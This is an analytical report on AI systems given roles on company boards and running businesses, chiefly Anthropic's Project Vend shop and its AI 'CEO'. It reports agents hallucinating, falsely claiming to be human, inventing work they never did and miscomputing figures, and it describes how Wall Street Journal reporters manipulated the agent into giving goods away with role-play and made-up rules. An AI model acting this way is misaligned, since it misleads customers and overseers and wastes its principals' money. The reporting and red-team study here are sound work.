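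IHC had also changed its account of who built the system. In 2024 it credited the Emirati AI company G42, working with Microsoft. A year later it said a company called aleria had developed Aiden entirely in the UAE. IHC may have replaced much of the software and kept the name. A company can swap the model behind an AI observer between two meetings without telling anyone, whereas replacing a human director normally takes a resignation or a shareholder vote.

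### SKAI: the strongest claim to a vote

Samruk-Kazyna is a fund that manages the Kazakh state's holdings in major companies, including energy businesses. Its *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as the region's first "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights". SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, according to Euronews (2025).

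The prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chaired SKAI's first board meeting on 17 October 2025. The agenda covered the fund's results for the first nine months of the year (Samruk-Kazyna, *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors*, 2025). Directors seldom disagree over a review of past results, so the meeting was a poor test of SKAI as a voting member. Neither the fund nor the government appears to have published any of SKAI's votes.

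Huseby noted that it is disputed whether a court would count SKAI's vote, and the question may never reach a court. In a company with many owners, a shareholder who lost a close vote could ask a judge to annul it, but Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the state, whose prime minister chairs the board.

Officials have since used the name SKAI for something much broader. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* describes it as a group-wide system with a platform for live company data and planned assistants for areas such as procurement, finance and legal support. These are plausible uses of a language model, but they make it harder to tell which software holds the board seat. Fergana News asked whether the appointment was simply a publicity stunt. It may partly have been, but the fund does seem to be building tools its staff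 will use.

Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in Abu Dhabi, claims a smaller role for AI. Its system, Maia, supports the investment committee, according to Index.vn, and the fund encourages its portfolio companies to use AI as a standing observer.

### How much one vote is worth

Suppose a board has seven members, six people and an AI system, and a proposal needs four votes to pass.

| Votes of the six people | If the AI system votes yes | If the AI system votes no |
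|---|---|---|
| 5 for, 1 against | Passes 6–1 | Passes 5–2 |
| 4 for, 2 against | Passes 5–2 | Passes 4–3 |
| 3 for, 3 against | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–4 |
| 2 for, 4 against | Fails 3–4 | Fails 2–5 |

The AI system's vote matters only when the people split evenly. If all six voted by coin toss, this would happen 31% of the time (20 of 64 combinations). But managers usually bring proposals that they expect the board to accept. If each person independently had a 90% chance of voting yes, an even split would happen about 1.5% of the time (20 × 0.9³ × 0.1³). Directors also discuss proposals before they vote and tend to agree, which probably makes even splits rarer still.

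The law weakens this vote further. If the human directors split 3–3 and the AI system votes yes, the losing side has good reason to argue that software can't be a director. If a court agrees, the proposal has only three votes and fails. A no vote isn't open to this challenge, but it doesn't change the result, because a tied proposal fails anyway.

Samruk-Kazyna's board had seven people in April 2025, according to KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025), so SKAI would be an eighth member if nobody left. Its vote would matter if the people voted 4–3 in favour, since a no from SKAI would produce a tie. The prime minister, as chair, could break that tie if the chair has a casting vote.

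An AI system could have far more influence by speaking before the vote than by voting. A convincing warning about a bad acquisition might change four directors' minds, and an observer can give that warning as well as a voting member can.

### Would an AI member improve a board?

The best argument for these systems is that directors have limited time and a lot to read. Most outside directors have other jobs and rely on papers its managers prepare to understand the company. Software can search seventeen years of board decisions, or compare the accounts of every subsidiary, before each meeting. Castrén & Snellman connect this with the directors' duty of care.

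An AI system also has the advantage of having no personal stake in a decision, which is close to the objectivity that NetDragon and Dictador claimed. Kahn reported that Deep Knowledge Ventures adopted VITAL partly to rely less on intuition and on personal dealings with founders. Such reliance is a problem in venture capital because an investor can easily mistake a charming founder for a good business.

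But a company can get all of this from an AI system that only advises the board. A vote doesn't give the system any more data, and it gives a share of the decision to something that can't be held liable for it. The system's lack of a personal stake is also a weakness as well as a strength. A human director who approves a reckless investment risks a lawsuit and a damaged reputation, and one who strongly objects can resign in public.

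There may also be too little data on the decisions that matter most. Brian Uzzi, a professor at Northwestern University, told Kahn that firms don't make enough major strategic decisions to train an algorithm well. A board that made ten such decisions a year would have 170 examples after seventeen years, many from markets that no longer exist. This objection is weaker than it was in 2019, because modern language models learn from far more than one company's records, but they still need evidence about whether the company's past choices were good.

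The more serious objection is that an AI director depends on whoever configures and briefs it. SKAI draws on the fund's own past decisions, so it may treat old habits as good practice, and it runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, in which the fund has long held a large stake. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs IHC and controls G42, Aiden's original developer (Fortune, 2024). Companies normally check for ties like these when deciding whether a human director is independent. If a chair can have an AI member's instructions rewritten before a meeting, that member's vote may in effect be a second vote for the chair.

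## Why did Claude's first shop lose money?

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a language model in charge of a tiny shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. This gave it delegated authority over a business, which the boardroom systems don't clearly have. Over about a month the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to TIME.

The shop lost money because the AI manager sold goods for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who pressed for one, and ignored at least one very profitable offer. The model could do the arithmetic, so why it ran the shop this way is less clear. Anthropic mostly blames the model's training as a helpful assistant and a lack of proper tools. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't show how much each mattered.

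### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (27 June 2025) describes the shop as a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed it, and Anthropic nicknamed this manager Claudius to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude. The chart of the shop's value runs from 13 March to 17 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*.

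The system prompt told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It also gave the machine's capacity and warned against ordering far more than would fit. The part of the prompt that Anthropic published contains no minimum profit margin and no rule about discounts.

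Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change the checkout prices and use Slack, a workplace messaging app where customers could ask for products and report problems. It also had an email tool for ordering stock and for paying Andon Labs an hourly rate to restock or inspect the machine. The email tool was simulated and couldn't reach the outside world. Claudius didn't know that Andon Labs was playing the wholesaler.

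Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, the founders of Andon Labs, told Latent Space's *Reality* that they built the first version of the shop in about three days, mostly by reusing code from Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business. They expected the agent to study which snacks sold well and order more of them. Instead, Anthropic's staff used Slack to request strange specialty items, and those requests became the most important part of the experiment.

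Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. It had less control over money. Backlund said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations* that the agent's bank balance was an entry in Andon Labs' database, and that people there checked large purchases. They approved most of them, but would have stopped something like a $6,000 titanium cube. Claudius did worst on prices and discounts, which nobody had to approve.

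### What it did well

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It also acted on an employee's suggestion to take pre-orders for unusual items, announcing a "Custom Concierge" service. This was sensible because pre-orders make a shop less likely to be left with unsold stock.

Claudius also refused when employees asked for instructions for making harmful substances, and TIME reports that some tried to buy methamphetamine, without success. But it seldom turned customers down over money. AI developers put a lot of effort into training models to refuse dangerous requests, but have had much less reason to train them to refuse requests for discounts.

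### Where the money went

Claudius's most expensive mistake was buying tungsten cubes. An employee jokingly asked for one, tungsten being a metal so dense that even a small cube feels surprisingly heavy. Others joined in, and Claudius ordered about 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to this purchase.

Customers clearly wanted the cubes, so ordering them wasn't obviously foolish. Claude's mistake was quoting prices before checking what the cubes cost. An item that people buy as a joke could probably have sold at a high margin.

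Claudius also missed an easy sale. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs about $15 online in the US. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. The sale would have made about $85 before delivery and labour costs, roughly two-fifths of what the shop lost over the whole period. The customer may have been testing Claudius, but it could have asked for payment up front.

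Claudius also priced its everyday stock poorly. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. A lower price wouldn't have helped much, so the obvious response was to stock something else. Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, when it took Sumo Citrus, a large mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95.

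For a while, Claude also told customers to send payments to a nonexistent account on Venmo, a payment app. It had hallucinated the account, meaning that it presented false information as fact. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop lost any payments as a result.

Petersson also described poor budgeting by an agent at one of Andon Labs' real machines. The agent had roughly $1,600 and tried to buy five items at about $500 each. When the payment failed, it bought three, which left it with about $100 for everything else.

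Claudius also lost money by giving discounts. Employees persuaded it over Slack to issue discount codes, and many others got it to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that customers often succeeded by arguing that it was unfair for someone else to have a code when they didn't. Each concession therefore cost the shop more than it first appeared to, because it gave everyone else in the office an argument for the same deal.

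### The 25% staff discount

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. A staff discount normally goes to a small share of a shop's customers, but an employee pointed out that 99% of Claudius's customers worked at Anthropic. If they also made 99% of the purchases, the discount cut the average price by almost 25%.

Suppose that a can costs the shop $2.00 and has a list price of $2.50.

| | No discount | 25% staff discount |
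|---|---|---|
| Price to an employee | $2.50 | $1.875 |
| Profit on that can | $0.50 | −$0.125 |
| Profit on 100 cans, 99 of them sold to staff | $50.00 | −$11.88 |

Higher sales to employees would increase the loss, since the shop loses 12.5 cents on each can they buy. To break even on staff purchases, the shop would have to raise the list price to about $2.67. At $3.33, it would earn its 50 cents per can again, but staff would pay about $2.50, the same as without the discount.

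Claudius told the employee that this was an excellent point. After more discussion it announced a plan to simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering the codes again. The agent could evidently work out the right policy when somebody led it through the problem, but it didn't apply that policy when the next customer asked for a code.

### Helpfulness, tools and memory

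Research beyond this one shop gives some support to Anthropic's suspicion that helpfulness training was to blame. Developers commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. People often prefer answers that agree with them. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) argues that training a model to be agreeable in this way inclines it to concede too early in a negotiation, even if it reasons well.

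Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a study of controlled bargaining between AI agents. The agents worked out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get a better deal, and sellers were more accommodating than buyers. This makes it less likely that Claudius was soft only because Anthropic's staff were unusually persistent, but it doesn't show that helpfulness training was the cause.

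The closest evidence comes from other vending machines. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven in the offices of AI and related companies and had used six language models to run them. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes all the agents as very sycophantic. None had made a meaningful profit, and some gave discounts even when explicitly told not to.

The report adds that agents did better when someone reminded them of the profit goal and asked whether a plan was feasible. That suggests the goal had too little influence on their replies, which is a different problem from being unable to work out a sensible price. Claudius's instructions set the goal once, while customers sent requests all day. Petersson said he had wanted an entrepreneur that might wait for five more people to ask for a product before stocking it, but the agent behaved like an assistant and fetched what each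 person wanted.

However, helpfulness can't explain all the failures. A helpful assistant would have gladly found a customer six cans of Irn-Bru, especially for $100, but Claude didn't. It also invented a Venmo account, which helped nobody.

Missing tools probably explain some of the rest. Claudius had no customer relationship management software to keep track of customers and their requests, so a good offer could easily get lost in a long series of chats. Anthropic proposed adding such a system, along with better search tools, stronger prompts and regular reviews of the business. In a later phase, Anthropic made the purchase cost of each item always visible to the agent, which directly addresses the tungsten mistake.

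Memory was a third problem. Claudius may have lost track of its decision to abolish discounts, much as Luna later lost track of its employee handbook. This would explain why the discount codes came back, but so would sycophancy. Claudius's notes from those days might distinguish the two explanations, but the published account doesn't include them.

For the longer term, Anthropic suggested training models specifically for business by rewarding sound decisions. That could make an agent firmer with customers, but a model that learns to pursue profit may also learn to mistreat people for it.

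### The agent that claimed to be a person

Claudius also behaved strangely in ways that had little to do with money. On the afternoon of 31 March, it referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". During the night it claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family the Simpsons.

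Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Claudius wrote in formal business language and objected that Backlund's very short Slack replies were unprofessional. Petersson said that Claudius first claimed to be human during this dispute, then repeated the claim to customers it was talking to at the same time.

On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. In one message it said it was already standing at the machine and would be there until 10:30. Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or deliver anything. Claudius then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

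Someone asked whether this was an April Fool's joke. Claudius's notes soon described an imaginary meeting with Anthropic security, where it learnt that somebody had modified it, as a prank, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave employees this explanation, apologised, and went back to running the shop. Petersson estimated that the episode lasted more than 36 hours.

Nobody has established the cause. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, said "we just genuinely don't know" when asked about the blazer and tie in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. Anthropic notes that the set-up was somewhat deceptive, since Claudius had been told it was using email when its messages went through Slack.

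The system prompt may also have contributed. It called Claudius a digital agent but also gave it a name, a home office and a business to own, and most writing about small-business owners is about people. Once a false claim is in the context window, a model may treat it as fact and add details that fit.

In a similar story from Backlund, Claude mentioned a friend from a conference on international snacks while running the shop. When staff suggested inviting the friend to speak at the office, Claude answered that it had only chatted with the friend briefly and wouldn't feel comfortable asking.

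The date may also have played a part, since a model given the date "1 April" might produce pranks as people do on that day. The trouble began on 31 March, which counts against this explanation, but perhaps not decisively, because the blazer and the promise of deliveries came the next morning. Researchers could test it by replaying the same messages many times with a different date. Anthropic doesn't report having tried this.

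In an office experiment, the result was mostly confusion. A business that depended on the same agent could have lost its only restocking service over a conversation that never took place. Anthropic also worried that if many businesses used agents built on similar models, those agents might go wrong at the same time for the same reason.

### One shop, no control group

Project Vend's first phase tested one model in one shop. No person ran the same shop for comparison, nor did a second copy of Claude with better tools or stricter instructions. Even without a comparison, Anthropic's judgement that Claudius did worse than a human manager would is reasonable, because selling tungsten below cost was an obvious mistake. But it is unclear whether a competent person could have made a profit there, since free drinks were available nearby and Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work.

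The size of the loss isn't very informative either. The shop lost only about $200, and an office joke about tungsten led to the steepest fall. An equally gullible agent might have roughly broken even in an office where nobody asked for tungsten.

The customers were also far from typical. Anthropic says its staff started trying to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on the day Anthropic published its results that he had immediately wondered how gullible the machine was and whether staff could be trusted not to trick it.

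Andon Labs' founders disagreed about how much it mattered that the shop was in an AI lab's office. Petersson thought the office was probably less realistic than the simulation, since ordinary customers who didn't know an AI was in charge would just buy their snacks. Backlund replied that people will try to trick any AI agent they can chat with. He seems right about shops that negotiate over Slack, and much of Claudius's trouble came from doing so. Petersson's view seems right for a machine with fixed prices and no chat.

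*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) includes Project Vend in a survey of ten tests in relatively open settings, alongside an experiment in which Claude played a Pokémon game. Such tests are good at revealing problems nobody had thought to look for, such as Claude claiming to be wearing a blazer, but much worse at measuring how common a problem is or identifying its cause.

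Testing the explanations separately would require several versions of the shop, each with one change from the original. One could show the agent its costs, another could remind it of the profit goal every hour, and a third could use a different model. Anthropic's later phase changed the model, the instructions and the tools, so its better results don't show which explanation is right.

### The forecast of AI middle managers

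Anthropic wrote that it wouldn't hire Claudius to expand into office vending, but concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". It expected better scaffolding and more capable models to fix many of the failures, and pointed out that in some cases an AI manager only has to match human performance at a lower cost.

Claudius, like Luna, is better described as a "manager" than a "chief executive", because people had already set the goal and the limits. Anthropic left open whether such managers would replace existing jobs or lead to new kinds of business, and did not say when either might happen.

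The forecast depends much more on the expected rate of progress than on the shop's results, which would fit a pessimistic forecast just as well. Anthropic sells the models that would do this work, so it has an interest in an optimistic forecast, although it was open about the losses.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out in early 2025, and later models have run shops differently. In June 2026 Petersson told Latent Space that newer models were less likely to act as assistants and do whatever a customer asked. Backlund said that Claudius, by then running on a later Sonnet model, had become better at avoiding prices that were too low.

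## Did an AI chief executive improve the work of other AI agents?

An AI chief executive probably did not improve the work of another AI agent in the best-known trial of the idea, Anthropic's Project Vend. The shop run by the AI agent Claudius began to make money in the project's second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. By then Claudius had an AI boss, Seymour Cash. But Cash approved most of the concessions it was supposed to prevent, and so much else had changed that Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable in spite of Cash.

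### A shop with a boss and a colleague

Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Sonnet 3.7 as the model behind Claudius, and Sonnet 4.5 later took over. Anthropic rewrote the instructions but didn't train a model specifically to run a shop. It also gave Claudius tools that the first shop had lacked, including a database of customers and orders, an inventory list that always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. Claudius could also create payment links to collect the money before ordering. The business, which Claudius named Vendings and Stuff, gained a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to New York and London.

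Backlund told Latent Space that a single agent served customers badly when it had ten Slack conversations at once, because it kept jumping between orders. Andon Labs therefore ran several branches of Claudius in parallel. The branches shared some memory, so customers still seemed to be talking to one shopkeeper.

Two new agents joined. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts and hats. The other, Seymour Cash, became chief executive after a chaotic vote on its name briefly gave the job to a human employee.

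Petersson said that Claudius wasn't putting the finances first, so Andon Labs prompted Cash to always prioritise profit. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius reported back in a Slack channel for the agents. Cash also decided whether to grant Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. Cash therefore had delegated authority over prices and concessions, while people still approved purchases.

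### Eight approvals for every refusal

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. Cash refused more than 100 requests for leniency but granted about eight times as many, which would mean more than 800 approvals, or about 89% of requests.

Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Each of these costs the shop the whole price of a sale, whereas a discount costs it only part. The high approval rate could mean that Claudius had learnt to ask only when a customer had a strong case, but these increases make that less likely.

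Whether the change saved money depends on how many refunds there were beforehand, and Anthropic gives only the proportions. If every item sold for $10 and a typical discount were $2, one shop could save money while another lost money with the same percentage changes.

| | Discounts | Refunds | Revenue given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop with many refunds, before | 100 | 10 | $300 |
| Shop with many refunds, after | 20 | 30 | $340 |
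| Shop with few refunds, before | 100 | 2 | $220 |
| Shop with few refunds, after | 20 | 6 | $100 |

Backlund's account of the agents' conversations casts doubt on the judgement behind the approvals. Cash started out strict about margins but would allow an exception when Claudius explained that a customer was in a difficult situation. After more discussion, the two would end up with the same view. Logan Graham described the process more favourably to CBS News, as a negotiation in which the agents settled on a price to offer the employee. But a compromise between a lenient agent's price and a strict agent's price can still be below cost.

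### A mistake in the chief executive's sums

In a message that Anthropic published, Cash congratulated Claudius on $408.75 of revenue and reported $2,649.20 so far towards the quarter's target of $15,000. Cash gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the correct figure is $12,350.80.

The error is $63.55, about half a percent of the gap, and probably made no difference. Cash's figure would be right if revenue had been $2,712.75, so Cash may have combined numbers from different times. Or it may have written a plausible number, as language models sometimes do when they work without a calculator.

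The choice of revenue as the target matters more, because an agent could reach $15,000 while losing money, for example by selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Cash did prohibit this in its message by requiring a margin of at least 50% on every price. Margin normally means the share of the price left after paying for the item, so a hat that cost $10 would have to sell for at least $20.

The shop may not have followed the rule. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reads Anthropic's product chart as showing a margin of over 40% on stress balls, the most popular custom product, and a 50% loss on hats bearing the shop's name. Some of those sales may predate the rule, but Anthropic wasn't sure why the hats were so cheap.

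### Why a second copy of the model adds little

Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. Those shared weaknesses matter because a reviewer is useful only if it catches mistakes the first worker misses.

Suppose each agent, judging alone, would accept 20% of the bad deals that customers propose. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4% of bad deals (0.2 × 0.2). If they always fall for the same deals, both will accept 20%, and the boss has added nothing except cost. For cases in between, with *p* as each agent's error rate and *ρ* as the correlation between their errors:

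share of bad deals that both accept = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With an error rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.8, about 17% of bad deals still get through.

Cash made errors similar to Claudius's despite its ruthless prompt, partly because it heard about customers' troubles from Claudius, which had already taken their side. Petersson also suspects that both agents remained helpful assistants underneath. When they talked for hours, their own messages filled the context window and left less room for news from the shop. He thinks this let them drift back towards the behaviour they had learnt in training.

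The shop's onion contract is an example of a shared blind spot. An engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January. If the price had risen above $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it had fallen below, the engineer would pay the shop. At $0.90 a pound, the shop would have owed $100, and the proposed terms included no fee for taking that risk.

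Another employee then pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. The law was probably in the model's training data, since it is a popular piece of trivia, but neither agent checked. A rule requiring a legal search before any new type of contract might have caught the problem without a second agent.

### Transcendence and the nuclear refund crisis

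People at Anthropic sometimes woke up to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, the agents celebrated almost 13 hours of work and a pipeline of business "across 4 continents", although the shop had machines on only two. Petersson said that when the agents' messages were grouped by similarity, a language model labelled one cluster as religious and existential. Anthropic compared the conversations with the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had discussed when it released the Claude 4 models.

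Andon Labs' safety report of August 2025 describes similar behaviour in a shop with two operations agents and a chief executive. This was probably the same shop, since the staff matches Claudius, Clothius and Cash. The agents were wordier and less professional in writing to each other than to customers, and their language became more extreme as they replied to one another.

When a customer suggested selling gym membership cards, for instance, an operations agent that had only just begun its research predicted more than $500 a month "with zero risk". The CEO agent repeated the prediction and called it an "empire transformation" instead of asking what the estimate was based on.

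The CEO agent reacted much more strongly to a delay in refunds. Andon Labs staff paid refunds by hand, and they didn't respond for a while as customers asked for their money. The agent logged a wait of just over 30 minutes, called it a "nuclear payment apocalypse", declared the business destroyed, and created many notes and tasks that meant almost nothing. Andon Labs warns that agents in this state can stop using their tools efficiently. The notes may also prolong the panic if the agent rereads them.

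Some of the language came from people's instructions. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs had prompted a CEO agent to build a "vending empire" and to act like an evil, super-efficient chief executive. The word "empire" is therefore poor evidence that the agent wanted power. The prompt less easily explains the word "nuclear" or why the language kept escalating. Andon Labs saw no agent act on these grand statements.

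Over months of working together, neither operations agent tried to overrule or bypass the CEO agent. This is mildly reassuring, but the CEO agent approved nearly all their requests, so they had little reason to disobey it.

In a later clash, Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would handle it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't read the message until it was too late. Cash complained that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders. Software that let only one agent buy an item at a time would have prevented the problem.

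### Required checks and separate jobs

Anthropic counted mandatory procedures among its most effective changes. New instructions made Claudius research the price and delivery time before answering a product request. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

This kind of check adds a fact from outside the conversation. A customer's sad story doesn't change the supplier's price, whereas Cash's opinion depended heavily on what Claudius had told it. The check also applies to every request, so it doesn't rely on the agent remembering earlier mistakes.

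Clothius helped because it had its own tools and a clearly separate job, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Many of its products, including some tungsten cubes, made a decent profit. Humans deserve part of the credit for the cubes, which became much easier to sell profitably after Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them.

By June 2026, Cash had moved to managing new projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius dealt with everyday requests. Backlund told Latent Space that the shop needed less supervision from Cash because Claudius's pricing had improved. He also thought that Andon Labs had experimented too little with teams of agents to know which arrangements work best.

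### Who earned the profit?

According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chart shows heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October. Anthropic had introduced a new model, instructions and tools, added agents, and opened machines in other cities, and the chart can't separate their effects.

Anthropic's staff also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have raised profits even without a change in management. Better prompts helped to reduce unwise discounts, so Cash may not have caused all of the 80% fall.

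Anthropic had machines in three cities and could have run a fairer test. Cash could have supervised some machines for a month while the others had no AI boss, and then the two groups could have swapped, which would partly correct for differences between the offices. Nobody measured the effect of either the procedures or Cash, so Anthropic's view that the procedures helped and Cash didn't is the informed opinion of people who watched the shop closely. It deserves some weight, especially since it makes their own idea look bad.

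### Controlled tests of AI bosses

Several experiments in 2026 compared AI teams more carefully. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) gave agents real bug reports from Python projects and judged their repairs with each project's own tests. A manager agent could only read and write text, while a worker agent could explore and edit the code. The experiment used a cheap model, GPT-5-mini, and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

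| Arrangement | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 200 | 51% |
| Stronger model reviews the cheap model's work | 199 | 53% |
| Stronger model directs the cheap model | 200 | 62% |
| Stronger model alone | 200 | 60% |
| Cheap model alone, smaller set | 50 | 44% |
| Cheap model directs another copy of itself, smaller set | 50 | 42% |

The last two rows come closest to Claudius and Cash. Liu concludes that a manager with no advantage in ability makes the work worse, but the gap between 42% and 44% is one task out of 50, which could easily be chance. Liu also warns that identical set-ups can differ by ten percentage points on small samples. A safer conclusion is that the second copy brought no visible benefit while using, by Liu's estimate, about five times as much text.

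The stronger manager did help, mainly by telling the worker what to investigate and how to make the repair. Reviewing finished work added only two points. Cash mainly set targets and ruled on requests, which is closer to reviewing. Liu's results suggest that a more capable model with a planning role might have done better, although a shop has no equivalent of a software test for checking decisions.

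Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested whether a manager should be able to send work back. Two teams with the same roles, models and data each wrote 43 business reports, one per laptop. The manager could order up to two revisions in one team but could only comment in the other.

The manager with more power got slightly worse reports from its team and used 51.5% more text. A panel of five language models rated the team's reports 4.62 out of 5 for usefulness, against 4.71 for the other team's. The two teams' first drafts were about the same on measures such as length and hedging. When told to revise, the writer kept most of the draft and added words such as "may" and "could", so the final reports contained 53% more hedging.

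As in Project Vend, one agent gave in to another without learning anything new, although here it was the subordinate that gave in rather than the boss. The drop in quality is small, however, and two human readers disagreed about it. One preferred the report from the team without forced revisions in 14 of 20 pairs, while the other did so in only 7 of 19.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that giving a manager the power to demand revisions is worthwhile when the manager can verify the work. This agrees with Anthropic's experience of required checks, but Agachan and colleagues' experiment couldn't really test it, because both teams copied the laptops' specifications almost perfectly and a manager had hardly any factual errors to find.

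An AI chief executive may also struggle when its advisers disagree. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) had five leading models divide a simulated company's resources, with four advisers representing different functions. The models nearly always produced valid plans, but their choices became more cautious and moderate the more deeply they engaged with conflicting advice. Moderation is sometimes right, but partial cuts help little when a company needs to close a failing product.

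### HurumoAI: a company staffed by agents

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI in June 2025 for his podcast *Shell Game*. He explained in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that every other co-founder and employee was an AI agent. The chief executive was an agent named Kyle.

The company did make a product, Sloth Surf, which sends an AI agent to browse the web for someone tempted to procrastinate, then emails them a summary. It opened to the public in November 2025 and had a couple of hundred users early on but no revenue, according to Shell Game's *Episode 8* (2026). Nearly a year after its founding, the company still hadn't raised any money.

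Kyle spent much of its time looking for investors. It listed more than 100 venture capitalists, sent them emails and pitched to one by video. Ratliff had suggested using the company's leadership by AI agents as the selling point. Kyle also made over 300 connections on LinkedIn and, at LinkedIn's invitation, spoke to more than 500 of its employees. LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day. Like Mika at Dictador, Kyle was most successful at representing its company.

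Little evidence suggests that Kyle improved the other agents' work. Ratliff created the agents, set up their meetings and learnt which prompts would take them off task. When he told them to celebrate the launch, one suggested dividing into dance teams of five, although there were only five agents. Their stored memories grew to hundreds of pages, and false entries had to be removed regularly.

Ratliff told Scientific American that about 10% of what the agents told him was invented, including work they had never done. This would be a serious problem for an AI boss that relied on such reports. If four subordinates each send one report, and each report has an independent 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Kyle would need to inspect the work to find out which reports were false.

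The agents were no better at supervising a human intern. They often forgot what they had asked her to do, so they couldn't check whether she had done it. A technical collaborator told Ratliff that the models had almost no sense of time and didn't learn from experience, even though they could reread their notes.

The agents cost a tiny fraction of human salaries, but Shell Game describes them as doing less than people would. Ratliff exchanged thousands of emails with them and found that he had often just replaced one kind of work with another.

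## How did people exploit the AI managers?

People exploited the AI managers mostly by talking to them. In the cases that Anthropic, Andon Labs and journalists have described, customers got the agents to cut prices or promise goods by arguing for hours, making up rules, forging documents and copying an employee's name. None of these cases involved breaking into the software. In the most thorough attack, in late 2025, reporters in the Wall Street Journal newsroom twice got an AI-run vending machine to stop charging for anything.

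### Three weeks in a newsroom

By autumn 2025, Anthropic's staff had been trying to trick Claudius for months and were losing interest. Anthropic therefore took both versions of the shop to the Journal, to test them with hostile customers in a place it didn't control. This was red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses.

The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, describes a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so customers were trusted to pay. Stern stocked it herself. Claudius started with $1,000, was told to make a profit, and set the prices. In the first version, Stern had to approve each purchase, while in the second, Claudius could place orders of up to $80 without approval.

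The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the same model as Anthropic's original shop. Before the channel opened to nearly 70 journalists, only a handful of people could talk to it, and it was strict. It refused to order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions" and objected to selling cigarettes and underwear.

Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to persuade Claudius that it was a machine from 1962 in the basement of a university in Soviet Moscow. After several hours and more than 140 messages, Claudius announced that everything would be free for two hours the following Monday. It called the event an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" and presented it as market research.

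Rob Barry, the Journal's director of data journalism, made the giveaway open-ended. He told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and had to stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero, although the rule was obviously made up and even a real one would have had nothing to do with prices.

Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. It ended more than $1,000 in the red. Stern's headline gives the loss as hundreds of dollars, perhaps because the newsroom later returned the PlayStation. Stern, who had no stake in the shop's profits, must have approved these purchases if the first version's rules still applied.

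### A boardroom coup by PDF

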